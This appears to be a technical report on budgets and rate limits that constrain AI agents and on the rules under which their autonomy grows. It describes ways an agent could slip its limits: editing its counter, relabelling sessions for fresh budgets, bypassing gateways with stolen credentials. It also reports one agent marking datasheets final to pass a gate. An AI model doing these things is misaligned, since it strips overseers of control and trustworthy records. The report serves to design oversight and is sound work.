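A target of 99.9% over 10,000 decisions gives an error budget of 10. The operator widens the agent's autonomy while plenty of the budget remains, moves towards human review as errors use it up, and stops all expansion when it is gone. The paper writes autonomy at time t as a(t) = g(B_remaining(t)), where g can be any function that never falls as the remaining budget rises. If each call counts as a decision, the company could allow 2,000 calls a day with six or more errors left in the budget, 1,000 with one to five, and 500 with none.

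The proposed budget covers both safety and cost, so invented actions, breaches of policy or scope, and cost overruns all count against it. With a single total, an overpriced search and the use of a stolen password would each count as one error in a budget of ten. Telukunta and colleagues also suggest displaying the budget by type of violation. An operator could go further and allow no violations of the most serious types.

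A fixed target permits more errors as the limit rises. At 99.9%, the company accepts one error every two days at 500 calls a day and ten errors a day at 10,000. To keep to one every two days at the higher limit, it would have to raise the target to 99.995%. Chance also considerably affects whether an agent stays within a small error budget. An agent that meets the 99.9% target exactly would exceed 10 errors in about 42% of periods of 10,000 decisions. The budget is better at catching clearly worse agents, since one with twice the permitted error rate would stay within it only about 1% of the time.

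Nobody appears to have tested the rule itself. In three studies, Telukunta and colleagues classify 62 publicly documented failures, the features of 22 software tools and the controls described in 35 deployments. The studies address the wider framework, and none compares agents whose autonomy follows an error budget with agents whose autonomy doesn't. They say they have operated the mechanisms behind their principles, but they publish no results from this and leave controlled simulation to future work.

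### Raising, lowering and starting again

An operator should write down the conditions for raising the limit before the phase begins, or it may be tempted to accept whatever happened as good enough. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), which presents a conceptual model for self-managing company systems, includes milestones for moving between phases and specifies in advance what would refute its hypotheses. It reports no measurements.

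By the 3k/T result, an operator that accepts an upper bound of U events a day needs a phase of at least T = 3k/U clean days before multiplying the limit by k. For recoverable events, the company might accept 0.2 a day, so doubling the limit would take 30 days and quadrupling it would take 60. A day should count only if the agent did representative work and somebody checked it. After the last counted day, the operator should wait long enough for slow reports to arrive. It also needs enough reviewers for the higher limit and, as Bilal and colleagues propose, stricter approval gates and rollback triggers.

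Raising a limit in smaller steps leaves more time to react. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a company runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month. The period for which it can be 95% confident of no mishap drops to 10 months. If it instead adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the period never falls below 15.4 months.

Reductions should need less evidence than increases, because an unnecessary reduction loses only some work. The company could return to 500 calls automatically after a serious event, a set number of near misses or a growing backlog of unread logs, but require a person to approve any increase. A single serious event in 7,000 calls raises the 95% bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or 1.4 events a day at 2,000 calls. In Bishop and colleagues' method, one such event removes all confidence because it shows that the system has a fault.

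A new clean streak isn't enough to restore the higher limit, because it can happen by luck. An agent that causes a serious event every four days on average will take about four months to have a clean fortnight, and will cause some thirty events in that time. The operator should therefore find and fix the cause before starting to count clean days again, and keep the earlier events in the record. Bishop and colleagues add that repairs to machine-learning systems may not steadily reduce the failure rate, so the repaired agent needs testing too.

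An agent should normally return to the first limit after a change of model or a major change to its instructions, tools or credentials. The old record still has some value if the operator has good reason to think the new version is no worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through an example in which a self-driving vehicle moves to a setting that is probably less demanding. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting and no scenarios from the old one, confidence in the vehicle's safety is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises this only to about 89.9%.

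A longer clean record for the old version can even reduce confidence in the new one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows how this happens when assessors assume the worst case consistent with their beliefs. The record gradually rules out the possibility that the old version was dangerous, but not the possibility that the old version was safe and the new one isn't. This second possibility starts out unlikely but becomes more probable as the first is ruled out, and only testing the new version can reduce it.

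Frequent model updates therefore limit what an operator can show from clean operation alone. If the company changes models every six months and restarts the count each time, it can collect at most about 360,000 clean calls at 2,000 a day. That is enough to support a bound of one serious event in 60 days, but not one in 100 days.

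## How limits are counted and enforced

A limit of 2,000 calls holds only if the counter records each call in time for the system to refuse the next one. A budget in money or tokens is harder to enforce this way than a plain count, because the operator learns how much a call used only afterwards. Most published methods come from technical documents about controlling costs, but the same accounting can limit calls or the changes an agent makes to a live system.

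### One budgeted call

OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026) shows how to give each task its own budget. In the example, a customer-support agent has $0.02 to answer a question about an order. The example uses invented prices per million tokens: $4 for ordinary input, $2 for input the provider has stored from an earlier call, $8 for input it stores for the first time, and $20 for output.

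Before sending the call, the program works out the most it could cost. The API counts 1,200 tokens in the request, and the program caps the answer at 250 tokens. It can't know which input price will apply, so it uses the highest for all 1,200 tokens:

(1,200 × $8 + 250 × $20) / 1,000,000 = $0.0146.

The program sets this amount aside and sends the call. The provider then reports 300 ordinary input tokens, 400 stored earlier, 500 newly stored and 200 output tokens, so the actual cost is

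(300 × $4 + 400 × $2 + 500 × $8 + 200 × $20) / 1,000,000 = $0.01.

The program records this as spent and releases the other $0.0046.

| Step | Spent | Set aside | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the task | $0 | $0 | $0.0200 |
| Reserve the highest possible cost | $0 | $0.0146 | $0.0054 |
| Record the actual cost and release the rest | $0.0100 | $0 | $0.0100 |
| Refuse a second call that could cost $0.0146 | $0.0100 | $0 | $0.0100 |

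A second call with the same usage would have cost $0.01, exactly the amount left, but the program refuses it because it might have cost more. Half the budget stays unspent only because the budget is barely larger than one reservation. With a budget of $5, the same rule would leave less than $0.0146 unspent, or about 0.3%.

Sometimes the program can't tell what a call cost. If the connection fails, for example, the provider may still finish the request and charge for it. OpenAI's controller then keeps the reservation and blocks the task permanently. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents with restricted permissions, releases the reservation if the call certainly never started, and charges the maximum if the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists. If the accounting fails after a call has changed something outside the system, the change remains.

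A call budget needs no price estimate, since the reservation is always one call. But the operator has to decide what counts as a call. Many programs use a library that automatically retries failed requests. If it retries each one up to twice, the provider may receive 6,000 requests while the agent's program counts 2,000. OpenAI's controller accepts only a client with automatic retries switched off.

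A budget in money also depends on the estimate being the most a call can cost. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested a similar controller in 382 sessions with real models, and none exceeded its cap. But he warns that the method is weaker for models that reason at length before answering, because some providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the cap on the answer's length doesn't limit. OpenAI's controller would count these tokens in the output total and block the task if the total was too high, but only after the call had overspent. For these models, Khan recommends relying first on the provider's own limits on reasoning.

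### Several agents calling at once

A simpler method is to check the balance, send the call and add its cost afterwards, without reserving anything. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes this kind of budget in LiteLLM, a gateway program that passes calls to model providers. In its example, a session with a $5 limit ends at $5.0032. An agent that makes one call at a time can exceed the limit by at most the cost of its last call.

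The overshoot can be much larger when agents share a budget. Suppose fifty agents have together spent $4.90 of a $5 budget, and each is about to make a ten-cent call. If all fifty check the balance before any of them records a cost, every call passes and the total reaches $9.90. A limit on the number of calls can fail in the same way. If 1,999 of 2,000 calls have gone out, fifty agents may each see that one is left and make it, bringing the total to 2,049.

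Reserving solves this only if the program checks the balance and makes the reservation in a single step that no other agent can interrupt. Programmers do this with a lock, which makes each agent wait until the one before it has finished. When Khan had several agents draw on one budget, they overspent in all 30 runs without a lock and in none with a properly locked counter. He also found this fault in 11 of the cases he collected from public bug reports. His own software also prevents a program from compiling if it copies a budget or uses it twice. This protects against careless programming, but Khan doesn't claim that it would stop an agent trying to escape its budget.

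A lock inside one program doesn't protect a budget that several programs share. Engineers at Microsoft found this while testing TokenOps, their system for controlling the cost of agents. A research agent and a summarising agent ran as separate programs on one task with a $2 cap. Each counted its own spending from zero, so together they could spend $4 without failing a check. The engineers moved the count to a single record that both agents read and updated.

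Checking a shared record before every call adds a network delay. TokenOps avoids this by default: each program reads a local copy of the total before a call and updates the shared record just after it. The local copy may be out of date when several agents call at once, so the strict check that TokenOps also offers is better for operators who need a firm limit.

Reserving each call before making it rarely adds a significant delay, since a model often takes seconds to answer. Mohammadi measured 2.6 microseconds for a typical reservation and confirmation, and a few hundred thousand such pairs per second when 32 parallel threads on one machine shared one total. If each of Anthropic's 30,000 agents made a call every five seconds, they would need 6,000 pairs per second. But Mohammadi's test ran in one machine's memory without saving anything permanently, and a counter that has to survive a crash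 or serve several machines would be slower.

Reserving too much can also hold up agents that share a budget. Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, though the median was only 2.5. If fifty agents share a $5 budget and each ten-cent call reserves 62 cents, only eight agents can call at once. The other forty-two have to wait or try again, even though the group has spent almost nothing. Counting the tokens exactly brings the reservation close to the actual cost but adds about one to two seconds to each call.

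### Where to put the counter

The operator can put the counter in the program that runs the agent, in a gateway that the calls must pass through, or in the model provider's account. The agent's program has the most information about each call, including which task it belongs to. OpenAI's example controller keeps the count there, and so does the one in Docker's *Budget*, which documents Docker's software for running agents. But an agent that can run commands on the same machine may be able to edit the budget, restart the program, or find the credential and call the provider directly. OpenAI and Docker offer these budgets to control costs and don't claim that they resist tampering by the agent.

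A gateway can run on a separate machine that the agent has no permission to change. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends enforcing budgets outside the agent's control loop, so that manipulated instructions can't lead the agent to ignore them. This works only if the agent can't bypass the gateway. *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, which focuses on security, assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent. Its design keeps tool credentials on separate servers and blocks most other network routes.

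However, sending model calls through the gateway is optional, and the sample network rules let the agent contact a model provider directly. Under those rules, the gateway can count the agent's tool calls and its changes to the cluster, but not its model calls or tokens. To limit model calls or tokens at the gateway, an operator also has to block the agent's direct access to model providers.

The gateway also has to identify whose budget to charge. Cloudflare (2026), which runs a commercial gateway, lets operators set budgets by user, team or application. It warns that the gateway accepts the application's labels without verifying them unless the operator adds a separate identity check. LiteLLM similarly identifies a session by a label in the caller's request, so an agent that can change this label can give itself a new $5 budget. Even with the same label, an agent may get a new budget every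 hour, because LiteLLM's session counters expire after an hour by default. If the hour runs from the first call, an agent working for 24 hours could use 24 budgets, or $120.

A counter in the provider's account is the hardest for the agent to alter. But it counts only calls to that provider on that account, so it leaves out emails, web requests and calls made with somebody else's credential. An agent that obtained an administrator's credential might be able to raise the limit. Anthropic, for example, lets enterprise customers change spending limits through its API with an administrator's key that has the necessary permission. The operator should keep such keys off any machine the agent can use.

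The best arrangement sets limits in more than one place. A counter in the agent's program can stop one faulty task early, a gateway can limit the day's total, and a limit in the provider's account can stop the spending if both fail.

### Separate budgets for calls and changes

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* sets separate budgets for tool calls, changes, tokens and spending, and uses an example to show why. An agent manages programs through Kubernetes, a widely used system for running them on clusters of computers. The agent keeps restarting a service that fails because its database is down, and each restart makes the problem worse. No attacker is involved, and the paper describes such loops as the most likely harm in practice.

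Suppose an agent repeatedly tries to restart a service, and each attempt takes two tool calls to read the logs and one to restart the service. A budget of 300 tool calls would allow 100 restarts. A budget of five changes an hour would stop the agent after five restarts, when it had used only 15 tool calls. An agent that spent the same hour reading thousands of log entries would make no changes, but it could run out of tool calls or tokens.

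The design also includes a circuit breaker that can stop the agent before its budget runs out. It acts when repeated repairs to the same object fail, when the gateway keeps refusing the agent's requests, or when a change doesn't improve the measurement that triggered the alarm. The gateway then hands the incident to a person. The circuit breaker might end the restart loop after two attempts, where the budget would allow five. It depends on someone choosing the right measurement, so the budget is still useful if the measurement is misleading.

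The cluster checks each change a second time, and this check applies even if the agent bypasses the gateway with a stolen credential. The sample rules forbid an agent to delete a service or reduce it to zero running copies, but they apply to each request separately and keep no running total. An agent that bypassed the gateway would therefore escape its budgets but still be bound by the bans. The paper reports no measurements of how well any of these controls work.

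### Fixed and rolling days

The effect of a daily budget also depends on when the day starts. Cloudflare offers both fixed periods, which reset at midnight for a daily budget, and rolling periods. Suppose an agent with a budget of 2,000 calls enters a loop at 11:20 p.m. and makes 50 calls a minute. With a fixed reset, it uses its first 2,000 calls by midnight and another 2,000 by 12:40 a.m., for a total of 4,000 in 80 minutes.

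A rolling daily limit applies to the calls made in the previous 24 hours. If the limit is 2,000 and an agent makes 2,000 calls between 11:20 p.m. and midnight, it has to wait until 11:20 the next evening, when the first call drops out of the count. No 24-hour period can therefore contain more than 2,000 calls. The only extra work for the operator is storing the time of each call, which is a small amount of data.

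The counter can also refill continuously. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes this method for the company's per-minute limits. With a daily budget of 2,000 calls, the counter would gain about 1.4 calls a minute, up to a maximum of 2,000. An agent that started with a full allowance could make about 2,111 calls in the first 80 minutes and 4,000 in 24 hours. This method limits a sudden burst almost as tightly as a rolling day does, but allows up to twice the budget over a full day.

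With all three methods, the agent gets new calls even if nobody has read the log, unless the shutdown lasts until a person restarts the agent. If a manual restart is impractical, the operator can move a fixed reset from midnight to nine in the morning, so that an agent stuck in a loop gets its second budget when someone is likely to notice.

### Which settings block calls at OpenAI and Anthropic

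Providers use similar names for settings that do different things. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes both spending alerts and hard limits. A monthly amount blocks calls only if the operator also turns on enforcement. Anthropic's customer tiers have monthly caps that block calls, and customers can set lower limits.

| Setting | Period | What happens at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | Month | Sends a message, and calls continue |
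| OpenAI hard spend limit | Month | Refuses calls, possibly after slight overspending |
| Anthropic cap for the customer's tier | Month | Refuses calls until the next month or a higher cap |
| Anthropic limit set by the customer | Month | Refuses calls until the next month or a higher limit |
| Anthropic rate limit | Minute | Refuses calls until enough allowance has refilled |

The spending limits in the table are all monthly. An operator who sets a $3,000 limit, hoping to spend $100 a day, could spend it all on the first day. For a daily limit, the operator can use a gateway such as Cloudflare's or keep its own count.

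OpenAI's hard limit doesn't take effect instantly, and the company warns that recorded spending can slightly exceed it. It gives no figure for the delay. An operator can apply the limit to one project or to the whole organisation. A project limit suits an agent better because reaching it blocks only that project's calls.

On Anthropic's platform, the equivalent of a project is a workspace. Anthropic warns that a limit on the default workspace may miss some usage, including sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts. Customers who buy access to Claude, Anthropic's model, through Google Cloud or AWS can't set a limit on the default workspace. The organisation-wide limit covers all this usage, but an operator should still give an agent its own workspace.

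Anthropic says its limits are meant to reduce misuse as well as manage capacity. Its limit on input tokens per minute generally doesn't count text stored from earlier calls, so a customer can process more input than the stated limit. In Anthropic's example, a customer with a limit of 2 million tokens a minute can process 10 million if 80% of the input is stored text. An agent that sends the whole record of its task with every call may reach such a percentage. A limit on requests per minute has no exception for stored text.

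The agent's program also has to check why a call failed. When a customer reaches the cap for its tier, Anthropic returns error code 429, the same as for a rate limit, with a more specific code inside. A program that reads only the 429 may keep retrying for the rest of the month. Anthropic will refuse every attempt, but the agent will still be running and may be able to use other services. An automatic shutdown should therefore end the agent's process when it receives the specific code.

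The effect of a setting can change. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) welcomed a new monthly limit for OpenAI projects, which the company then said would reject any requests above it. *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, a discussion on OpenAI's user forum, quotes a different description, in which requests continued and the limit only triggered alerts. OpenAI now offers both kinds of limit. An operator can check which kind it has by setting a very low limit on a test project and seeing whether calls fail.

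Operators who base their own automatic shutdown on a provider's usage reports have to allow for delays in those reports. An older edition of Anthropic's guide to its usage reports states that data typically appears within five minutes of a call and sometimes later. With a five-minute delay, an agent making 50 calls a minute can make 250 more before the call that crossed the limit appears in the report, and 50 such agents can make 12,500. The guide's current edition, *Usage and Cost API*, recommends a newer system for new programs. OpenAI's cost reports show only daily totals, and the company warns that they can't show whether a task has enough budget left for its next call.

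### Limits for one task and for the whole account

An account-wide limit can miss one task that goes badly wrong. Suppose an operator's agents complete 1,000 tasks a month for about $2 each, under a monthly cap of $3,000. If one task gets stuck in a loop and costs $500, the month's total is about $2,500 and the cap never takes effect. If the loop continues, it uses up the remaining money and the cap stops every other task as well.

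In arguing for TokenOps, Microsoft's engineers write that agents spend money by the task, but most gateways count it by request, credential or team. TokenOps attaches one identifier to all of a task's calls, including those made by other agents working on it, and charges them to one budget. OpenAI's and Cloudflare's limits act on a running total, so the engineers overstate their case when they claim that a monthly cap acts only after a company has added up the month's spending. But a running total for the whole account doesn't show that one task has cost 250 times as much as the others.

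A limit on each task has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't restrict the number of tasks. Docker acknowledges that each new session with its software starts with a new budget, so a program that opens 100 sessions with a limit of 50 cents each could spend $50. Within a session, an agent and its helpers share one budget because, according to Docker's documentation, a main agent could otherwise multiply its budget by creating more helpers.

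AWS's limits per reasoning cycle, per task and per day address both weaknesses. AWS recommends enforcing all of them before each call rather than sending alerts afterwards. The company with the battery-materials agent could add a limit of 250 calls per question to its daily limit of 500. When the publisher's server returned the damaged file, the agent would then have stopped after 250 calls on that question instead of 360, leaving 110 for another question.

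Docker acknowledges two other gaps. Its spending limit doesn't cover models for which the software has no price, such as one that the operator runs on its own machines. Docker displays a warning but records the cost of those calls as zero. The operator can enter a price or set a limit in tokens instead. Docker also checks its limits only between turns, so a model call or tool that has already started can finish after the limit is reached. Docker advises leaving some headroom, which is enough for cost control but doesn't help if the action in progress is itself harmful.

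### Slowing down or stopping

Operators disagree about what should happen as an agent nears its limit. AWS prefers gradual throttling, but it also wants automatic cutoffs for individual sessions that run out of control and human approval for new capabilities that would raise costs considerably. In its view, an unusually busy agent should slow down, while one stuck in a loop should stop. A counter alone can't distinguish between these cases.

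In *SPOQ*, a paper on a method for coordinating programming agents, Carbowitz and Kumar (2026) report that one of their agents ran the same installation command more than 100 times and used about $15 in tokens before anyone detected the problem. They estimate that ten or more such agents could cost over $100 an hour. They now recommend a budget of 50,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens for a standard task, which comes to $1.50 at the prices they list, or a tenth of what the runaway agent used. They also recommend a warning at 80% of a budget, slowing the agent at 90% and stopping it at 100%, but give no evidence that these percentages work better than others.

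With a budget of 2,000 calls, a warning at 80% and a slowdown at 90% give people more time to react. An agent making 50 calls a minute triggers the warning after 32 minutes and would reach its limit eight minutes later. If the operator slows it to five calls a minute at 90%, it reaches the limit 44 minutes after the warning. The agent makes no more calls in total, so the delay does not add to the harm if the harm depends on the number of calls. If the harm comes from something that continues between calls, such as a program the agent has started, the extra time may make it worse.

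Slowing an agent without eventually stopping it does not enforce the budget. If the agent in this example continued at five calls a minute for the rest of a 24-hour day, it would make 8,820 calls. A hard stop limits calls more firmly, and the operator can still slow the agent first.

TokenOps also tries to redirect a task before stopping it. At about 80% of the budget, it switches the agent to a cheaper model and instructs it to answer from what it already has. If the next call could exceed the remaining budget, TokenOps lowers the limit on the answer's length or stops the task. Microsoft's engineers treat stopping as the last resort because a mistaken stop interrupts useful work. In their test of 27 runs, these controls reduced the average cost of a run from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents and raised the number of runs that finished within the cap from 18 to 26. The test was small and didn't measure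 whether the answers were correct, which the engineers acknowledge a cost limit can't determine.

Cloudflare lets operators switch to a cheaper model when the budget runs out, instead of blocking calls. This reduces the cost of further calls without limiting their number. Switching is riskier when the budget's purpose is safety, because the operator may have no record of how the cheaper model behaves with the same tools and credentials, and the switch would happen when something may be wrong.

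OpenAI warns that a hard limit can interrupt services that customers are using. The limit may also stop an agent halfway through a change, leaving some of the company's files updated and others not. If the monitor is an AI model on the same account, a hard limit on the account also blocks the monitor's calls, and an agent that can still use other services continues unmonitored. The operator can prevent this by giving the monitor a separate project with its own budget, and by not setting an organisation-wide limit that the agent could use up.

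The operator also has to decide who can restart the agent. In Docker's software, an agent that reaches its step limit can offer the user the option to continue, but one that reaches its budget can't, and somebody has to raise the limit in the configuration. In TokenOps, a stopped task stays stopped until an operator resumes it. Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's monthly limits, calls work again at the start of the next month, even if nobody has found out why they stopped.

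## Published rules under which limits rise

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google raise their customers' limits in steps, based mostly on how much a customer has paid or used. The social network X also raises limits in steps for AI programs that write notes on its users' posts, but it bases the increases on how people rate the notes. X's rule is the only one of the four that depends on what the AI system has produced.

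### Usage tiers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Each provider sorts its customers into usage tiers, and each tier has its own monthly spending cap and rate limits.

| Provider | Monthly cap in the first standard paid tier | Monthly cap in the highest standard tier | What moves a customer up |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $500 | $200,000 | Total credit purchases of $100, then $500 |
| Anthropic | $500 | $200,000 | Usage history and account standing |
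| Google | $250 | $20,000 to over $100,000 | Payments of $100, then $1,000, with 3 and 30 days since the first payment |

OpenAI automatically raises a customer's monthly spending limit when the customer's purchases reach the next threshold. A customer that has bought $100 of credit can spend up to $5,000 a month, and one that has bought $500 can spend up to $200,000. The rule sets no waiting period, so a new customer can qualify for the highest cap on its first day.

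Caps this high are a poor substitute for a daily budget. Suppose an agent's calls each use 1,000 tokens and cost one cent. OpenAI's first paid tier limits its Astra model to a million tokens a minute, or 1,000 such calls, so the agent could reach the $500 cap in 50 minutes. In the highest tier, it could make 15,000 calls a minute and spend $200,000 in about 22 hours.

OpenAI also restricts how fast a customer's traffic can grow. Once a customer sends a million input tokens a minute, OpenAI advises the customer to increase its traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. It may refuse calls from a customer whose traffic grows faster, even if the customer is within its other limits. At the recommended pace, traffic can still grow fortyfold in about two and a half hours. That is slow enough for OpenAI's servers to adjust but leaves the customer little time to find out whether an agent is behaving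 well.

Anthropic may start new customers in an Evaluation tier with limits below the standard ones, and describes these lower limits as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse. The limits rise automatically as a customer builds up a usage history. According to Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*, customers can't move up by making a deposit or purchase, but they can request higher limits once they use at least half of their current ones. As an exception, Anthropic moves organisations that receive monthly credits through a Team subscription to at least its Build tier, whatever their usage history, so that they can spend the full credit.

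A Google customer reaches Tier 2 after paying $100 and waiting three days from its first payment, and Tier 3, the highest tier, after paying $1,000 and waiting 30 days. The payments can be for any Google Cloud service, so a company that has spent $1,000 on file storage can qualify for Tier 3 without having called a Google model. Google says it may, in rare cases, refuse an upgrade because of other factors.

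For some customers, Google also limits spending in any ten-minute period, to $10 in Tier 1 and $200 in Tiers 2 and 3. A runaway agent would need about four hours to reach the monthly limit of $250 in Tier 1, but only about an hour and a half to reach the $2,000 limit in Tier 2. A Tier 2 customer would therefore have less time to notice the problem and could lose more money.

All three companies say their limits help prevent abuse. OpenAI's example is somebody flooding its service with requests, and Google says its ten-minute limits protect customers from unexpected charges. None claims that a customer in a high tier has a safe agent. The companies also don't specify in their rules what would move a customer back down a tier, so a customer doesn't lose its tier for reaching its cap every month because of a faulty agent.

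None of the three companies publishes daily call limits for its tiers. OpenAI and Anthropic publish limits per minute. Google limits requests per day for some models, but shows customers the numbers in their accounts instead of listing them publicly.

### How the providers' rules changed

*How to move up in Usage Tiers*, a discussion on OpenAI's user forum, quotes an old rule under which a customer could spend $10,000 a month only after paying $1,000 and waiting 30 days from its first payment. OpenAI later dropped the waiting periods and let a customer that had paid $1,000 spend $200,000 a month. It now requires only $500 for the same limit, still with no waiting period.

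An early version of Anthropic's rules also required a deposit and a waiting period, which was longer for higher tiers. A later version listed only credit purchases, from $5 for a $100 monthly limit to $400 for a $5,000 monthly limit. Credit purchases no longer count toward a higher limit.

OpenAI still uses payment to decide when limits rise but no longer uses time, while Anthropic has replaced both with a judgement of the customer's history and standing. Under Anthropic's current rule, evidence of misuse could affect a customer's tier. But the rule doesn't define good standing or how much use a customer needs, so an operator copying it would have to write its own definitions.

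### Ratings and quotas in Community Notes

Community Notes is a programme in which volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts on X. Other volunteers rate the notes, and X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, developers have been able to run AI programs that write notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company that makes the Grok models, describe the limits on these programs in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026).

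A new AI writer can't publish notes for volunteers to rate until it has passed three automated checks on its 50 most recent test notes. At least 95% must have working web links, and a classifier must label at least 98% as free of harassment and abuse. Another model scores how likely people are to find each note helpful. At least 30% of the test notes must score above the 20th percentile of notes that volunteers rated helpful, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile.

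Few writers fail the entry test. Of the 65 accounts that began the process, 13 never submitted 50 notes. Of the other 52, five failed, all on the model's predictions of helpfulness, and 32 went on to publish at least one note. The test therefore does little to separate good writers from mediocre ones, which is left mostly to the quota that follows.

The quota depends on the writer's hit rate over the previous 14 days:

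hit rate = (H − U) / (H + U + M),

where H is the number of notes that volunteers found helpful, U the number they found unhelpful, and M the number on which they reached no consensus. A note with no consensus counts only if it has at least ten ratings. A hit rate of 10% earns 50 notes a day, and a rate of 20% earns the maximum of 500.

For example, suppose a writer publishes 50 notes a day for two weeks, and all 700 count. If volunteers find 105 helpful and 35 unhelpful, the hit rate is 10% and the writer stays at 50 a day. If they find 175 helpful and 35 unhelpful, the hit rate is 20%, and the writer can publish ten times as many. These standards are demanding, since by Miller and colleagues' figures, human writers have a hit rate of only 1.4%, with 10.4% of their notes rated helpful and 9.0% unhelpful.

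This rule has two advantages over the providers' tiers. First, the limit falls automatically if the writer's work gets worse, because the calculation covers only the last 14 days. The full rule also has provisions for sudden drops in quality and sudden increases in output. Second, the requirement of ten ratings stops a writer from building up a record with notes that few people have checked.

A second set of conditions controls which posts the writer can work on. New writers see only posts for which several users have requested a note. To see posts with weaker signs of demand, a writer needs at least 100 notes, a hit rate of at least 5% and an unhelpful rate of at most 10%. For the largest selection, it also needs at least 100 more helpful notes than unhelpful ones over 90 days. A writer can therefore earn more of the same kind of work without also being given harder work. An agent's operator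 could likewise raise the number of calls in one phase and add a new tool in another.

Like an error budget with a fixed target, this rule allows more bad notes as the quota rises. In the example, 5% of the better writer's notes are unhelpful, which is two or three a day at the old quota and 25 at the new one. Community Notes can tolerate this because X doesn't show notes to the general public until volunteers have approved them, so most bad notes only waste volunteers' time. Miller and colleagues present the quota mainly as a way to use that time well. The same tenfold increase would be much riskier for an agent whose emails or payments take effect immediately.

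A writer may also be able to raise its hit rate by deleting notes that are likely to fail, unless the quota rule keeps counting them. SpaceXAI's own AI writer, the Community Writer, monitors early ratings and deletes such notes, which saves volunteers' time. A quota for each account also has little effect on a developer that can open several accounts. This is harder to do because new AI writers need an X account with a verified email address and phone number. The Community Writer uses multiple accounts, which Miller and colleagues say are for testing new features and models while keeping the main system reliable.

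R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an evaluation of the programme's first seven months with AI writers, says X had not published its criteria for admitting them. X does publish a limit for developers of 250 requests a day for managing notes, but this is half the maximum quota that Miller and colleagues describe. X calls the service a pilot in its documentation, so the lower number may be out of date.

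No AI laboratory appears to publish a schedule of daily model calls for its own agents. SpaceXAI comes closest, because its Community Writer is subject to the same entry test and quota as outside writers. But the quota limits the number of notes rather than model calls. The Community Writer may draft six versions of a note for a single post, three with each of two models, so a writer of this kind could produce 3,000 drafts for 500 notes, plus more for posts on which it submitted nothing. The quota is closer to a budget for changes than to a call budget, since it limits the actions that other people have to deal with but not the preparation.

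### Stopping until a person decides

A chemical engineering project relied on a person's decisions instead of a formula. In *ChemE-as-Code*, Schweidtmann (2026) had AI agents produce a preliminary design for an ammonia plant. He wrote the instructions, capped the budget and set rules for when the agents had to stop. One agent session coordinated the work and started a separate job for each section of the design. Another agent reviewed each job and accepted it or sent it back. The main stage took 60 sessions and about 27 hours.

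The project's design had to pass sets of automated checks, which Schweidtmann calls gates, before moving to its next stage. If a job couldn't pass a gate, it had to stop and report the problem instead of weakening the gate, and eight jobs did so. The agents referred some decisions to Schweidtmann, and the design passed one set of gates only after he accepted two exceptions to the layout rules.

One job took a shortcut by marking equipment datasheets as final so that a gate would count them, and a reviewing agent caught it. In any schedule that rewards an agent for passing a check, an agent that can edit the record being checked can reach the next stage without doing the work. The operator should therefore keep the evidence for an increase, like the call counter, where the agent can't change it.

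Agents also did most of the reviewing. They recorded 93 findings, two of them serious, in 26 sessions and sent work back 13 times. But the reviewers used the same model as the designers, and Schweidtmann doesn't consider them independent. No independent engineer has reviewed the design. Schweidtmann intervened eight times in the main stage, including to write the instructions, and mostly dealt with budgets, software faults and questions the agents had raised. This kind of human approval works only for problems that an agent notices and chooses to report.

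The recorded cost of all 63 sessions, including three in an earlier stage, was $255.31, or about $4 each. This total leaves out the session that coordinated the main stage, because nobody recorded its cost. A cap checked against the total would therefore not have counted spending by the one agent that could start all the others. Schweidtmann doesn't compare agents with and without caps, so the project can't show whether the caps made the agents behave better.

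### Which criteria are evidence of safe behaviour

Meeting a criterion is evidence that an agent is safe only if safe agents meet it more often than unsafe ones do. Suppose 80% of agents are safe enough for a higher limit. If the owners of safe and unsafe agents pay their bills equally often, 80% of the agents with paid bills are safe, and the operator has learned nothing about safety. If 90% of safe agents pass a test of their work but only 45% of unsafe ones do, about 89% of the agents that pass are safe.

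Payment shows that a customer can pay and perhaps that it is not using a stolen card. This helps a provider collect its money and may help it identify a customer who misuses the service, but it provides almost no information about the customer's agent. An agent stuck in a loop can even move the customer towards a higher tier, because it uses up credit and the customer then buys more. Anthropic's condition for requesting a higher limit, using half of the current one, has a similar problem, because that use shows a need for a higher limit only if the calls are useful.

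The age of an account is slightly better evidence, since it leaves time for complaints, refused payments and late discoveries of harm. But Google's 30 days pass whether or not the customer's agent does any work. Even if the agent worked at its full limit every day and somebody checked all of its work, 30 days would be weak evidence, because the move from Tier 2 to Tier 3 raises the cap at least tenfold. By the 3k/T result, 30 days without a serious event before a tenfold increase can't rule out one a day afterwards.

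Quality of work is the strongest of the automatic criteria because it depends on the agent's own output. In Community Notes, people outside the developer's control also judge that output, but they judge only the finished note. A note could earn high ratings even if the agent had used a stolen password to obtain its source. Rare events also barely change the hit rate. If one of the 700 notes in the example were a damaging falsehood that volunteers rated unhelpful instead of helpful, the hit rate would fall by less than 0.3 percentage points. A schedule based on average quality would therefore still need an automatic reduction after any serious event.

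Human reviewers can consider things that no formula covers, but the value of their approval depends on what they examine. OpenAI advises companies that build products on its models to limit each user's activity per day, week or month, and to consider a manual review for anyone who exceeds the limit. A reviewer who reads the user's calls could learn whether the user needs a higher limit or has a program stuck in a loop, but one who sees only the amount spent has no more evidence than the automatic tiers use.

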